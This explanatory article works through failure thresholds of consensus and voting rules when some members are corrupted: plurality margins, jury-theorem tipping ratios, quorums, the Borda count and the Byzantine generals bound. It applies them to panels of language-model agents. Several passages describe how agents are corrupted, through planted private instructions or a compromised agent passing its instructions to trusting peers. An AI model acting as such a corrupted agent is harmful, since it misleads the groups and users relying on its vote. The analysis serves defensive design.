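# Failure thresholds of consensus and voting rules when some agents are corrupted

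## What does it mean for a group's decision rule to fail?

A group decision rule turns the answers of several participants into a single decision. Committees vote, sensors average their readings, and computers exchange messages until they all hold the same value. People build such groups mostly so that one bad participant cannot settle the outcome alone. Researchers in computer science and voting theory have long asked how many bad participants a rule can tolerate before it fails. For many rules, the question has a precise answer once failure is defined.

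Suppose the seven *members* of a group are software agents that must approve or reject a payment, and an attacker controls two of them. A member is *corrupted* if an adversary or a manipulated input can steer its output. If f of a group's n members are corrupted, its *corruption ratio* is ρ = f/n. Here n = 7 and f = 2, so ρ = 2/7, or about 29%. The other five members are *honest*, which means only that they follow the procedure.

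Suppose the bank's server collects the seven members' votes and follows the majority, and the payment is fraudulent. If all five honest members vote to reject it, the attacker loses by five votes to two. With three corrupted members the attacker would still lose, four to three, but with four the attacker would win. A rule's *failure threshold* is the corruption ratio at or above which the rule no longer guarantees a stated property against the worst behaviour that the assumptions permit. The threshold here is one half for the narrow property that the group decides correctly whenever every honest member votes correctly.

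If two of the five honest members misread the invoice, the payment passes by four votes to three and the bank loses its money, even though ρ is still 29%. The votes were counted correctly, and the guarantee still holds because it never covered mistakes by honest members. A claim such as "tolerates up to half" is therefore close to useless unless it comes with the rule, the *fault model* (what corrupted members can do) and the kind of failure that the number excludes.

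### Counting, agreeing and estimating

The bank example was simple because everybody trusted one server to count the votes. The server used *plurality voting*, which picks the most frequent answer. Papers on language models usually call this majority voting, and the two are the same when there are only two options. Barborak, Malek and Dahbura (1993) explain in *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing* that if only one process uses the result, it can count the votes itself, because the count then fails exactly when that process fails. But if several processors depend on the result and must stay consistent with each other, a single counter becomes a single point of failure, so the group has to spread the voting among its members.

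Without a central server, each of the seven agents keeps its own ledger and acts on its own count. Suppose three honest members vote to approve and two vote to reject. The two corrupted members send "approve" to some of them, who count five to two in favour, and "reject" to the others, who count four to three against. The honest members' ledgers now disagree, even though each member counted correctly. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, described the same problem with processors that average their clock readings. A faulty processor reports different times to the other processors, so they compute different averages. Further rounds of messages can restore agreement, but if the messages are unsigned, this works only when corrupted members make up less than one third of the group. A group of seven can therefore tolerate two corrupted members,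 but a group of six cannot.

Numerical estimation is a third task, in which an answer can be slightly wrong. Suppose the seven agents estimate what the invoiced goods are worth. The honest ones answer 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, and the corrupted ones both answer 1,000. The mean is about 357 and the median is 101. Whether a median of 101 instead of 100 counts as a failure depends on how much error the user can accept, so any failure threshold for estimates must specify a tolerance. Agreement between members can also have a tolerance. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, consider generals who must attack within ten minutes of one another rather than at the same instant.

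People apply the threshold for one of these tasks to another, but this rarely works. The one-half threshold holds for the group with the server, but it may not hold for seven agents with separate ledgers.

### What a corrupted member can do

The mildest fault is a *crash*, in which a member stops sending messages. In a simple count, two silent agents out of seven do little harm. But if the bank sets a *quorum*, the number of matching votes a rule requires before it accepts a decision, at six, two silent agents can prevent the group from approving or rejecting any payment, even though neither has sent a false message. Designers often assume that computers fail only in this way. Lamport and colleagues agree that protection takes fewer resources under this assumption, but they think it can't be made where a system needs extremely high reliability.

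A member that gives everyone the same fixed wrong answer is worse, because its vote adds weight to the wrong side, though it cannot make honest members see different totals. Planted instructions tend to produce this fault. In *The Consensus Trap* (2026), which studies language-model groups where attackers hold the majority, each corrupted agent receives a private instruction to favour the same wrong answer.

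At the top of the scale stands the *Byzantine fault*, where a member may do anything at all. It can fall silent, push one false answer, or *equivocate*, that is, send conflicting messages to different members, as the two agents did with the ledgers. In the story that gave the fault its name, the traitors among the generals "may do anything they wish". A protocol that survives Byzantine members survives the milder faults as well, in the same number, but it pays for that in members and messages. Some algorithms therefore keep separate accounts. Lincoln and Rushby (1993), in *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model*, work on one that withstands Byzantine faults and can also take more faults of simpler kinds than the standard algorithms. (The version they started from had a published proof of correctness and was nevertheless flawed, as they found when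 they tried to verify it formally.)

Agents labelled "Byzantine" are not always free to misbehave in every way. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) lets its Byzantine language-model agents propose any value with any justification, but forbids them to equivocate, forge identities or suppress messages. The paper states these restrictions openly, and they are a sensible starting point. However, if all members receive the same messages, they can in principle agree by applying the same function to them, however many of the senders are corrupted. Such an experiment can therefore reveal rather little about the one-third limit, though it can reveal a lot about language models.

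An honest member that nobody has tampered with can still read an invoice carefully and get it wrong. *The Consensus Trap* calls an agent "honest" based on the prompt it received, and measures separately whether it answers correctly. Honest mistakes do not count towards f, even when several members make the same one because they share a model or a document. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) calls this kind of shared mistake, or *common-cause error*, "confabulation consensus".

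In the classical theory, an honest member carries out its algorithm exactly. A language model instructed to follow a voting procedure may garble it even without an attack, and a strict reading of that definition would count the model as faulty. The true f can therefore be larger than the number of agents attacked.

### Four properties of a decision

*Agreement* means that the honest members decide the same thing. *Termination* means that they eventually decide. These two conditions are easy to meet on their own. If all seven agents are programmed to answer "reject" to everything, the group always meets both.

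*Validity* rules this out by tying the decision to the inputs. A common version requires that if all honest members start with the same value, they decide on that value. A stricter one requires the decision to be a value that some honest member started with. Berdoz and colleagues use the strict version, counting a run of their game as "valid consensus" only if the honest members end on a number that one of them proposed at the outset. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, run a similar game but use "valid consensus" for any run in which all honest members finish with the same number, wherever it came from. Their criterion requires only agreement, so success rates from the two papers do not measure the same thing.

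*Correctness* means that the decision matches the true answer, which the other properties don't guarantee. If all seven agents read the same forged invoice, vote to approve it and record "approved", the group has agreement, validity and termination, but its decision is wrong and it loses the money.

The founding papers acknowledge this gap and deliberately work around it. Lamport and colleagues wanted all loyal generals to adopt the same plan, and they wanted to prevent a few traitors from making them adopt a bad one. The second requirement was hard to formalize because it needed a definition of a bad plan, so they replaced it with a condition on inputs that if a commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent. They argued that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan could be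 called bad. This is reasonable for a judgement call such as whether to attack a city, but it fails when a question has a right answer. If honest agents split three to two over the forged invoice, calling it genuine is still wrong. The same paper acknowledges a similar limit for machines. When a sensor is faulty, the protocol can ensure only that every processor uses the same reading, which may be meaningless.

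Which property matters most depends on the consequences of each failure. A stalled payment is a nuisance and a payment to a thief is a loss, but contradictory ledgers may be worse than either if nobody notices for a month. Raising the quorum from four to six makes a wrongful approval much harder, since the two corrupted agents now need four mistaken honest agents to join them instead of two, but it also lets those two corrupted agents block every decision.

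### Worst case and average

A failure threshold describes the worst case. Let S(a, x) equal 1 if the desired property holds when the corrupted members use strategy a and the honest members start from inputs x, and 0 otherwise. A rule guarantees the property with f corrupted members out of n if S(a, x) = 1 for every strategy the fault model permits and every x the assumptions allow. The threshold is the lowest ratio f/n at which S(a, x) = 0 for at least one permitted pair (a, x). An experiment instead estimates the average of S over the strategies and inputs the experimenters tried.

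The two can differ widely. In the earlier example of seven agents with a trusted counter, corrupting four of them puts ρ at 57%, past the threshold. The three honest members correctly vote to reject. If the four corrupted members coordinate, the fraud succeeds every time. If each of them votes by coin toss, the fraud succeeds only when all four vote to approve, so the group decides correctly in 15 cases out of 16. This result doesn't contradict the threshold, because voting at random is a weak attack.

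A group can also do badly when the corrupted share is below the threshold. If only two of the seven members are corrupted and both vote for the fraud, the group needs at least four of its five honest members to be right. When each honest member is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, this happens about 74% of the time, so one honest member working alone would do better. With no corrupted members, the group would be right about 97% of the time. Corrupting 29% of the members, well under one half, therefore removes the whole benefit of having a group. This does not violate the guarantee, which assumes that honest members do not err.

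Past the threshold, *some* adversary can succeed, but a given one may not. Anand and Pappas write that the one-third bound does not imply that the probability of consensus "will always collapse". Barborak and colleagues had made much the same point about computers that test one another for faults. A system designed to identify up to t faulty units may identify more if the pattern of test results is lucky. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports language-model agents "often exceeding" the bound of f < n/3. This is consistent with the bound, because a group can do well against particular attacks even when more than a third of its agents are corrupted.

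Below the threshold, the guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. For unsigned messages, Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives intact, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that a missing message can be detected. A broken line between two processors counts toward the number of faults the group can tolerate, because the other processors cannot tell it from a broken processor. Results like the one-third limit also describe what the best possible protocol can do. Anand and Pappas stress that the theorem asserts the existence of a correct algorithm and gives no guarantee for a group whose members update their answers in some other way. Seven language models discussing a payment, for example, are not running that algorithm unless someone has made them run it.

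### Where the question came from

The older of two relevant lines of work concerns juries. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters are each right more often than not, and err independently, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority. *The Consensus Trap* cites a related modern result that, under certain models of independent error, several common voting rules pick the answer that makes the observed votes most probable. Such theorems concern average performance and assume that the group's members make honest mistakes.

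The other line of work began in the late 1970s at SRI International, where engineers on a NASA-sponsored project called SIFT were trying to build one dependable computer out of several ordinary ones. The people working on the project formulated the agreement problem. Leslie Lamport, who joined them, recalls in a later note on the 1980 paper that engineers had generally assumed three processors were enough to tolerate one faulty one. Three are not enough if the faulty processor sends conflicting messages to the other two. The story of the generals came two years later and, by Lamport's account, was meant to attract attention to the problem. He had noticed how much attention a rival problem received because it came with a story about dining philosophers.

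Language models have revived the question because developers now combine them for much the same reason that engineers once combined processors. Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, names hallucination and single points of failure as the weaknesses that a group of models should overcome. The members read and criticise each other's answers, but *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) observes that no member can tell from its own position which messages to trust. Such a group needs both lines of theory, since its honest members make mistakes like jurors and its corrupted ones can behave like traitors. Even both may not be enough, because the classical results fix f, or an upper limit on it, in advance. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes a compromised agent that passes its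 instructions on to peers that trust it, until the whole network is compromised. A group of seven that starts with two corrupted members may therefore have more than two when it votes.

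## How many corrupted votes can a counting rule absorb?

When a trusted server counts the votes, a corrupted member cannot equivocate, because it sends one vote to one place. It can only choose which vote to send. Under plurality voting, it does the most harm by voting for the wrong answer that already has the most support, which gives that answer exactly one more vote.

Suppose the correct answer gets a votes from honest members and the most popular wrong answer gets b. If all f corrupted members back that wrong answer, it finishes with b + f votes. The correct answer wins if a > b + f, which is the same as

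a − b > f

Plurality therefore keeps the honest winner exactly when that winner's lead among honest votes is larger than the number of corrupted members. (If a − b = f, the two answers tie and the tie-breaking rule decides.) This *margin condition* has a version for every scoring rule, where voters give a fixed number of points to their first choice, second choice and so on. *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2007) shows that a lead is safe if it exceeds f times the points for a first place, which is one point in plurality voting.

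If every honest member is right, then a = n − f and b = 0, so the condition becomes n − f > f, or f < n/2. This is the one-half threshold from the payment example, and it holds for any group size and any votes the corrupted members cast.

The margin condition uses the lead among honest votes, which can't be determined from the final tally alone. One corrupted vote can change the lead in that tally by two, since it may have moved from the right answer to the wrong one. If eleven of the 60 voters on the winning side of a 60 to 40 result switch sides, the result becomes 49 to 51, so a lead of 20 is not enough to rule out a changed winner when eleven votes are suspect. *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) uses the standard term *margin of victory* for the smallest number of voters who could change the winner by voting differently.

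When there are two possible answers, replacing majority rule with another counting rule would not help much. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) compares rules under which each answer wins for half of all possible combinations of votes. Among these, majority rule minimizes the number of combinations in which an adversary who can change k votes can alter the result. With five voters and one changed vote, the adversary can alter the result in 20 of the 32 combinations, the ones that split three to two. Under a rule that always follows the first voter's vote, it can do so in all 32. This theorem concerns how often an attack can work, so it does not rule out a higher threshold. However, *The Consensus Trap* proves a majority barrier for *label-only rules*, which use only final answers, if they treat all members alike and all answers alike.

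### When honest members make mistakes

Condorcet's jury theorem is the usual argument for having a panel. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that if each of n independent members is right with probability p > 1/2, the majority's accuracy rises as members join and approaches certainty. The approach to certainty follows from the law of large numbers, which mathematicians already knew in Condorcet's day. According to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020), Condorcet's new contribution was to show that accuracy rises steadily with the number of members, and he used this to argue that wider participation makes correct decisions more likely.

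Corrupted members fit into this theorem quite easily. A member that always votes for the wrong answer is a juror whose probability of being right is zero. *More, better or different?* (2024), which reviews variants of the theorem, works with the average competence of jurors who differ in ability. If a share ρ of the panel has competence zero and the rest have competence p, the average is (1 − ρ)p. With two possible answers, a large panel is almost surely right if this average is above one half and almost surely wrong if it is below. Solving (1 − ρ)p > 1/2 for ρ gives

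ρ < (2p − 1)/(2p)

The right-hand side is the *tipping ratio*. It equals 50% when p = 1, but only 37.5% when p = 0.8 and 16.7% when p = 0.6. If honest members are right six times in ten, an attacker who controls a sixth of a large panel can decide its answers. (If the counter knew which members were always wrong, it could simply reverse their votes and gain from them. The attack works because the counter doesn't know.)

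A choice between two answers is the worst case for the honest side, because every honest mistake is a vote for the attacker's answer. With many possible answers, such as the result of a long calculation, mistakes may be spread so widely that no wrong answer gets a noticeable share of honest votes. The honest lead is then about p(1 − ρ)n instead of (2p − 1)(1 − ρ)n. The attacker has ρn votes, so the correct answer wins if p(1 − ρ) > ρ, which gives a tipping ratio of p/(1 + p).

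Both formulas are special cases of a more general one. Let d be the share of honest members who choose the correct answer minus the share who choose the most popular wrong one. The honest lead is d(1 − ρ)n, and the tipping ratio is d/(1 + d). The table applies the tipping formula to large panels whose corrupted members all back the same wrong answer.

| Honest accuracy p | Two answers | Four answers, errors spread evenly | Errors scattered over very many answers |
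|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| 0.6 | 16.7% | 31.8% | 37.5% |
| 0.4 | wrong without an attack | 16.7% | 28.6% |

Most honest members are wrong in the last row, but a plurality vote can still find the right answer if the wrong members disagree with each other. *Sharp Thresholds for Monotone Non Boolean Functions and Social Choice Theory* (2010) extends the jury theorem to more than two options and to large classes of voting rules. The right-hand column applies only if honest errors are scattered across different answers. An error with a common cause lowers d and moves the panel back towards the values in the two-answer column, or below them.

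The attacker also needs to know more when there are more than two possible answers. With two, a corrupted member only needs to know the right answer to vote for the wrong one. With more, the corrupted members must agree in advance on one wrong answer, ideally the one that honest members most often choose by mistake. Procaccia and Rosenschein describe as standard the assumption that manipulators know exactly how everyone else voted. This probably overstates what an attacker would know about a live panel of software agents, but a threshold that relied on the attacker's ignorance would be hard to trust.

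### A panel of five

Tipping ratios describe large panels, but most panels of language models are small. For example, a panel of five might choose between two answers, with each honest member independently right 80% of the time. The panel needs three correct votes to choose the right answer.

With no corrupted members, the chance of at least three correct votes out of five is 0.328 + 0.410 + 0.205, or 94.2%. With one corrupted member, at least three of the four honest members must be right, which happens 81.9% of the time. With two, all three honest members must be right, which happens 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time. With three, the two remaining honest members can't supply three correct votes, so the accuracy is 0%.

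One honest member alone is right 80% of the time. A single corrupted member therefore removes nearly all of the panel's benefit, and two make the panel much less accurate than one honest member. As with the group of seven, both cases stay below the one-half threshold.

Accuracy improves if the question has many possible answers and honest members never make the same mistake. With two corrupted members, the panel is right whenever all three honest members are, and it ties at two votes each when exactly two of them are right (38.4% of the time). If a coin toss settles the tie, accuracy rises from 51.2% to 70.4%, which is still below 80%.

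Adding members to the two-answer panel at the same corruption ratio pushes its accuracy towards 0% if that ratio is above the tipping ratio of 37.5%, and towards 100% if it is below. With two corrupted members in five (40%), the panel is right 51.2% of the time. With 200 in 501, almost the same ratio, accuracy falls to about 8%. At a ratio of about 20%, accuracy rises from 81.9% with one corrupted member in five to more than 99.9% with 20 in 101. A designer who responds to an attack by adding members with the same corrupted share needs to know which side of the tipping ratio the panel is on. If the members are drawn at random, the panel's corruption ratio can also be higher than that of the pool they came from.

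### Quorums and vetoes

Many groups use a quorum of q votes to decide whether to approve something, such as a payment, a code change or a new member, rather than to choose between answers. Suppose the honest members all vote the same way and are right.

If the proposal is bad, only corrupted members vote for it, so they can force a false acceptance when f ≥ q. If the proposal is good, the n − f honest members vote for it, and the corrupted members can block it when n − f < q, which is the same as f > n − q. For a group of seven, these conditions give the following numbers.

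| Quorum q | Corrupted members needed to force a false acceptance | Corrupted members needed to block a true one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 |

The two numbers in each row add up to eight, and in general to n + 1. Raising the quorum by one member increases the number of corrupted members needed for false acceptance by one and reduces the number needed for blocking by one. To be safe from both, a group needs f ≤ q − 1 and f ≤ n − q. Adding these gives 2f ≤ n − 1, so f must be below n/2 whatever the quorum. A bare majority, such as four out of seven, reaches this limit.

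A group that needs to prevent only one of the two failures can tolerate corruption in more than half of its members. With a quorum of six in a group of seven, five corrupted members (71%) cannot force a false acceptance on their own. But two members are then enough to stop all business, so the one-half threshold still holds for a group that must prevent both failures.

Mistakes by honest members worsen the trade-off between accepting bad proposals and blocking good ones. With a quorum of three, a panel of five with one corrupted member and p = 0.8 accepts 18.1% of bad proposals and blocks the same share of good ones. Raising the quorum to four cuts false acceptances to 2.7%, but the panel then blocks 59% of good proposals. With a quorum of five, the panel accepts only about one in 600 bad proposals, but it blocks every good one because the corrupted member always votes against them.

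A quorum of n is unanimity, which gives every member a veto. Designers sometimes add a veto to a rule that looks like a majority vote. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) defines a language for stating how software agents and people approve each other's work in software development. Its policies include "any" (a quorum of one), "majority" (more than half) and "unanimous". But a reviewing agent can also return the verdict "blocker", which stops the task under every policy. One corrupted reviewer can therefore halt the work even under "any", which looks like the hardest policy to block, so users can infer little from a policy's name about how many corrupted reviewers the process can tolerate. The design accepts visible stalls, which a human resolves, to reduce silent failures, and that seems right for code that is about to ship.

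Counting reviewers can mislead in the same system, because Prifti and colleagues allow reviewers to apply entirely different criteria. If only one of five reviewers looks for security holes and an attacker controls that one, the other four may honestly pass a dangerous change. The panel then effectively has one security reviewer, and even requiring a unanimous vote would not block the change. Prifti and colleagues also point out a smaller problem, which is that an even-sized panel can tie and reach no decision.

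### Rules that use rankings

Some groups ask members to rank the options instead of naming one. A ranking carries more information than a single vote, and the *Borda count* seems to be the rule that uses it most fully. With m options, each member gives m − 1 points to its first choice, m − 2 to its second, and so on down to zero for its last.

Suppose seven agents rank four suppliers for a contract using the Borda count, which gives 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for last. The five honest agents rank supplier A first and supplier B second. The two corrupted agents rank B first and A last to help B win. A gets 5 × 3 = 15 points, and B wins with 5 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 16. Under plurality voting, A would have won by five votes to two.

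The general case takes two lines. A's total is (n − f)(m − 1), and B's is (n − f)(m − 2) + f(m − 1). B overtakes A when f(m − 1) > n − f, which simplifies to

f/n > 1/m

With m options, each honest member who ranks A first gives it at least one point more than B, and each corrupted member can give B at most m − 1 points more than A. The failure threshold of the Borda count is therefore exactly 1/m for the property that an option wins whenever every honest member ranks it first. This threshold is one half with two options, one quarter with four and one tenth with ten.

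The weakness comes from the gap in points between first and last place. An honest member who slightly prefers A to B gives A a lead of one point, but a corrupted member who ranks B first and A last removes m − 1. Adding options therefore gives a corrupted vote more influence, even if nobody wants them. If members can nominate options, an attacker could lower the threshold by nominating a few hopeless suppliers, without corrupting anyone else.

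*Pairwise-majority rules* avoid this problem. They compare the options two at a time, and an option that beats every other head to head, called the Condorcet winner, wins. In the supplier example, A beats B by five votes to two, however low the corrupted members rank A. When all honest members rank A first, A wins each comparison by at least n − f votes to f, so these rules elect A as long as fewer than half of the members are corrupted. *Instant-runoff voting*, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, has the same threshold in this case, because more than half of the members rank A first.

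When honest members disagree, A stays the Condorcet winner if its honest lead over each rival exceeds f. If its lead over any rival is f or less, the group may end up in a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Pairwise rules resolve cycles differently and resist manipulation to different degrees.

*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) compares voting rules in a simple model. Each voter adopts the same reference ranking with probability θ and otherwise ranks the options at random. In a large electorate, some coalition can almost always manipulate the result if θ is below a critical value, and almost never if it is above. A rule with a lower critical value therefore needs less agreement among voters to resist manipulation. The critical value is 0 for instant-runoff voting, 1/7 for a group of pairwise rules that includes maximin (which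 picks the option whose worst head-to-head result is best), and at most 1/4 for any pairwise rule. For plurality, it approaches 1/3 as options are added. For the Borda count with m options, it is (m − 2)/(m + 1), which is 1/4 with three options and about 0.73 with ten.

Durand's manipulators are voters who prefer another option and misreport their rankings to get it, and any number of them may join in, so these critical values are not corruption ratios. The results agree with the 1/m threshold only in that the Borda count gets worse as options are added. Durand also tested the model on rankings derived from Netflix ratings and from political elections collected by FairVote. The predicted order of the rules held in both sets, with a few exceptions. On the Netflix data, a coalition could manipulate instant-runoff voting in fewer than 12% of cases, regardless of the number of options.

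On average, however, the Borda count can look sturdier. In *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition*, Pritchard and Slinko propose a measure called the average threshold coalition size, and find that in large electorates with three or four options the Borda count scores highest of all scoring rules. But *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances* quotes limits for how often an election is open to manipulation at all, and these are about 1/2 for the Borda count, 7/24 for plurality and 3/16 for Copeland's rule, a pairwise method. The Borda count may therefore be open to manipulation more often but need a larger coalition on average. For a group that expects a deliberate attack, the worst case of 1/m seems the better guide, because an attacker can wait for a question on which honest members agree about second place.

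### When √n votes are enough

Some results in voting theory appear to give a much lower threshold than any discussed so far. In an election with n voters, a coalition of roughly √n can often decide the winner. For a million voters, that is about a thousand people, or 0.1%.

Procaccia and Rosenschein derived both sides of this result for scoring rules. If the coalition grows more slowly than the square root of the number of honest voters, it almost never matters. This needs only independent votes with a minimum amount of randomness in them. If it grows faster than the square root, but still makes up a vanishing share of the electorate, the outcome depends on what the honest voters are expected to do. Where two or more options tie for the highest expected score, the coalition can almost always choose between them. Where a single option is ahead in expectation, the coalition almost always fails.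 (This second half of the result also assumes that all honest votes follow the same distribution.)

The √n therefore comes from assuming that honest votes are balanced. Suppose 10,000 honest voters each toss a fair coin between two answers. The expected lead is zero, but the actual lead for one answer is typically about √10,000 = 100 votes, and it stays under 200 about 95% of the time. By the margin condition, a coalition of 200 can then pick the winner in about 95% of elections. If each honest voter is instead right with probability 0.55, the expected lead is 1,000 votes, random variation is still about 100, and 200 corrupted votes almost never change the winner. The attacker needs around 1,000, which is one eleventh of the whole electorate and exactly the tipping ratio (2p − 1)/(2p) at p = 0.55. The tipping ratio is zero at p = 1/2, and the √n results describe what happens near that point.

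Later work covered more rules and the case of about √n manipulators. Xia and Conitzer (2008), in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, studied a class that includes nearly every rule in common use. Under what they call natural assumptions, if the number of manipulators grows no faster than nᵃ, with a below 1/2, the probability that they can manipulate the election shrinks at least as fast as n to the power a − 1/2. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, studied coalitions of size c√n and found that their chance of success rises smoothly towards one as c grows from zero. For many common rules, Xia finds that each additional manipulator, up to about √n, increases the probability of success by an amount of the order of 1/√n.

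Mossel and colleagues explicitly assume that every option keeps at least some fixed probability of winning, however large the electorate becomes. This excludes elections with a clear expected leader, and they note that electing an option whose chance of winning approaches zero would take a coalition proportional to n. Xia allows for elections with or without a clear leader, and finds that the likelihood of influence rises sharply at a coalition size of around √n for some distributions of votes and around a fixed fraction of n for others.

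Experimental results match the smooth version. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010) found that a coalition of about √n voters could make a randomly chosen candidate win roughly half the time under single transferable voting, which for one seat is the same as instant runoff. Under the veto rule, each voter in effect votes against one option. For this rule, *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (Walsh, 2009) fitted the probability that a coalition of f voters succeeds with the curve 1 − (2/3)e^(−f/√n), which gives one third with no coalition, 75% at f = √n and 91% at f = 2√n.

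The designer of a panel has some reason not to worry much about the balanced case, in which honest votes are evenly split. If honest members have no idea of the answer, the panel was useless even before the attack. If the question is a matter of preference, either outcome is defensible, much as Lamport and colleagues argued about their generals. Durand also observes that elections typically have one option that is stronger overall than the rest, which suggests that the balanced case is uncommon.

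A large crowd of barely competent voters is especially vulnerable to corruption, even though the jury theorem looks most impressive for such crowds. Ten thousand independent voters who are each right 51% of the time reach the right answer by majority about 98% of the time, but their expected lead is only 200 votes. Adding 200 corrupted voters, 2% of the total, lowers the majority's accuracy to 50%, and adding 400 lowers it to about 2%. An attacker can therefore take over the crowd's decisions with far fewer corrupted voters than the one-half threshold suggests.

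## Why is one third the limit when members must agree by exchanging messages?

Without a trusted server to count the votes, corrupted members can send conflicting messages to different members, which can prevent agreement even in a group of three.

To explain the problem, Lamport and colleagues describe a commander who sends the order "attack" or "retreat" to two lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. The lieutenants can tell each other which order they received, but their messages are *oral*, meaning that the sender controls everything in them. A lieutenant can therefore misreport what the commander told him.

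Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. If the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 is lying, Lieutenant 1 must attack. But the commander may instead be a traitor who sent each lieutenant a different order, and Lieutenant 2 may be telling the truth. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. In the second case, Lieutenant 2 has an order to retreat and a report of an order to attack, so by the same reasoning he must retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then do opposite things.

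Further discussion doesn't help if the traitor keeps his story consistent. The blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains that with three parties, if B and C accuse each other without proof, A cannot decide whom to trust. Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be "very suspicious" of the informal argument they present, because they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results. They cite the 1980 paper by Pease and colleagues for a rigorous proof.

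### Six machines in a ring

Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Merritt published a short, rigorous proof in 1985. One version concerns consensus, where each member starts with the value 0 or 1. They assume that some protocol lets three members, A, B and C, tolerate one corrupted member, meaning that the honest members always decide the same value, and if they all start with the same value, they decide that one. The protocol consists of three programs, each exchanging messages with the other two.

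Now suppose we connect two copies of each program in a ring, in the order A, B, C, A′, B′, C′ and back to A. Each copy still has one neighbour of each of the other two types. C, for example, exchanges messages with B and A′, and cannot distinguish A′ from A. A, B and C start with 0, and A′, B′ and C′ start with 1.

Certain pairs of neighbours in this ring are in exactly the same position as two honest members of a real group of three, even though the protocol guarantees nothing about the ring as a whole.

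1. B and C both start with 0, and all their outside messages come from A and A′. In a real group, a corrupted A could run the other four programs on its own computer and send B and C the same messages. B and C would be honest members that both started with 0, so both must decide 0.
2. A′ and B′ both start with 1, and all their outside messages come from C and C′. A corrupted C could produce these messages in the same way, so A′ and B′ must both decide 1.
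3. C starts with 0 and A′ with 1, and their outside messages come from B and B′. A corrupted B could produce these, so C and A′ must decide the same value.

C decides 0 by the first step and A′ decides 1 by the second, which contradicts the third. The assumed protocol therefore can't exist.

In his lecture notes, Roughgarden (2021) calls this the "hexagon thought experiment" and identifies two ideas behind it. The first is simulation, which gives a corrupted member a general method for sending conflicting messages. It only has to run the honest software several times with different inputs. The second is indistinguishability, which means that an honest member can't tell which of two situations it is in, even though they require different actions. The attack fails if members sign their messages with keys that the attacker doesn't have, because the attacker then can't imitate them.

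Lamport and colleagues extend the result to larger groups by letting each of three generals stand in for several members. Suppose a protocol allowed six members to tolerate two corrupted ones. If each general ran the programs of two members, a single traitor would control only two of the six programs, which the protocol tolerates. The three generals would then reach agreement despite the traitor, which is impossible, so the six-member protocol can't exist. The same argument rules out every group of three or more with n ≤ 3f, because such a group can be split into three parts of at most f members each. Agreement by unsigned messages therefore needs at least 3f + 1 members.

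### Four members are enough for one traitor

Lamport and colleagues also give an algorithm that reaches this limit. With a commander, three lieutenants and at most one traitor, the commander first sends each lieutenant an order. Each lieutenant then tells the other two which order he received. Finally, each lieutenant follows the majority of the three orders he has, counting a missing message as "retreat".

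| Traitor | Lieutenant 1 holds | Lieutenant 2 holds | Lieutenant 3 holds | Loyal lieutenants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3, who reports "retreat" after a loyal commander orders an attack | attack, attack, retreat | attack, attack, retreat | (traitor) | attack |
| Commander, who sends attack, retreat, attack | attack, retreat, attack | attack, retreat, attack | attack, retreat, attack | attack |
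| Commander, who sends attack, retreat, nothing | attack, retreat, retreat | attack, retreat, retreat | attack, retreat, retreat | retreat |

A traitorous commander can choose which order the lieutenants follow, but he can't make them follow different ones. In a group of three, each lieutenant would have only two orders to compare, and if they differed, there would be no third to break the tie.

With two traitors, one round of reports is no longer enough, because the commander and a lieutenant may both be traitors, and that lieutenant can tell his colleagues different things about the order he received. In the algorithm for m traitors, OM(m), each lieutenant therefore acts as the commander in OM(m − 1) to send the order he received to the other lieutenants.

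The proof that this works for more than 3m generals has two cases. If the commander is loyal, at least 2m of the lieutenants are loyal and at most m are traitors. The loyal lieutenants pass on the true order successfully, so it is the majority on every loyal lieutenant's list. If the commander is a traitor, at most m − 1 traitors remain among at least 3m lieutenants, which is few enough for OM(m − 1) to deliver every report consistently. All loyal lieutenants therefore get the same list and take the same majority.

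The number of messages grows very quickly. One order takes 9 messages with four generals and one traitor among them, 156 with seven generals and two traitors, and 3,609 with ten generals and three traitors. With 100 generals and 33 traitors, it takes about 10⁶⁵. To hold a vote, each general must also take a turn as commander.

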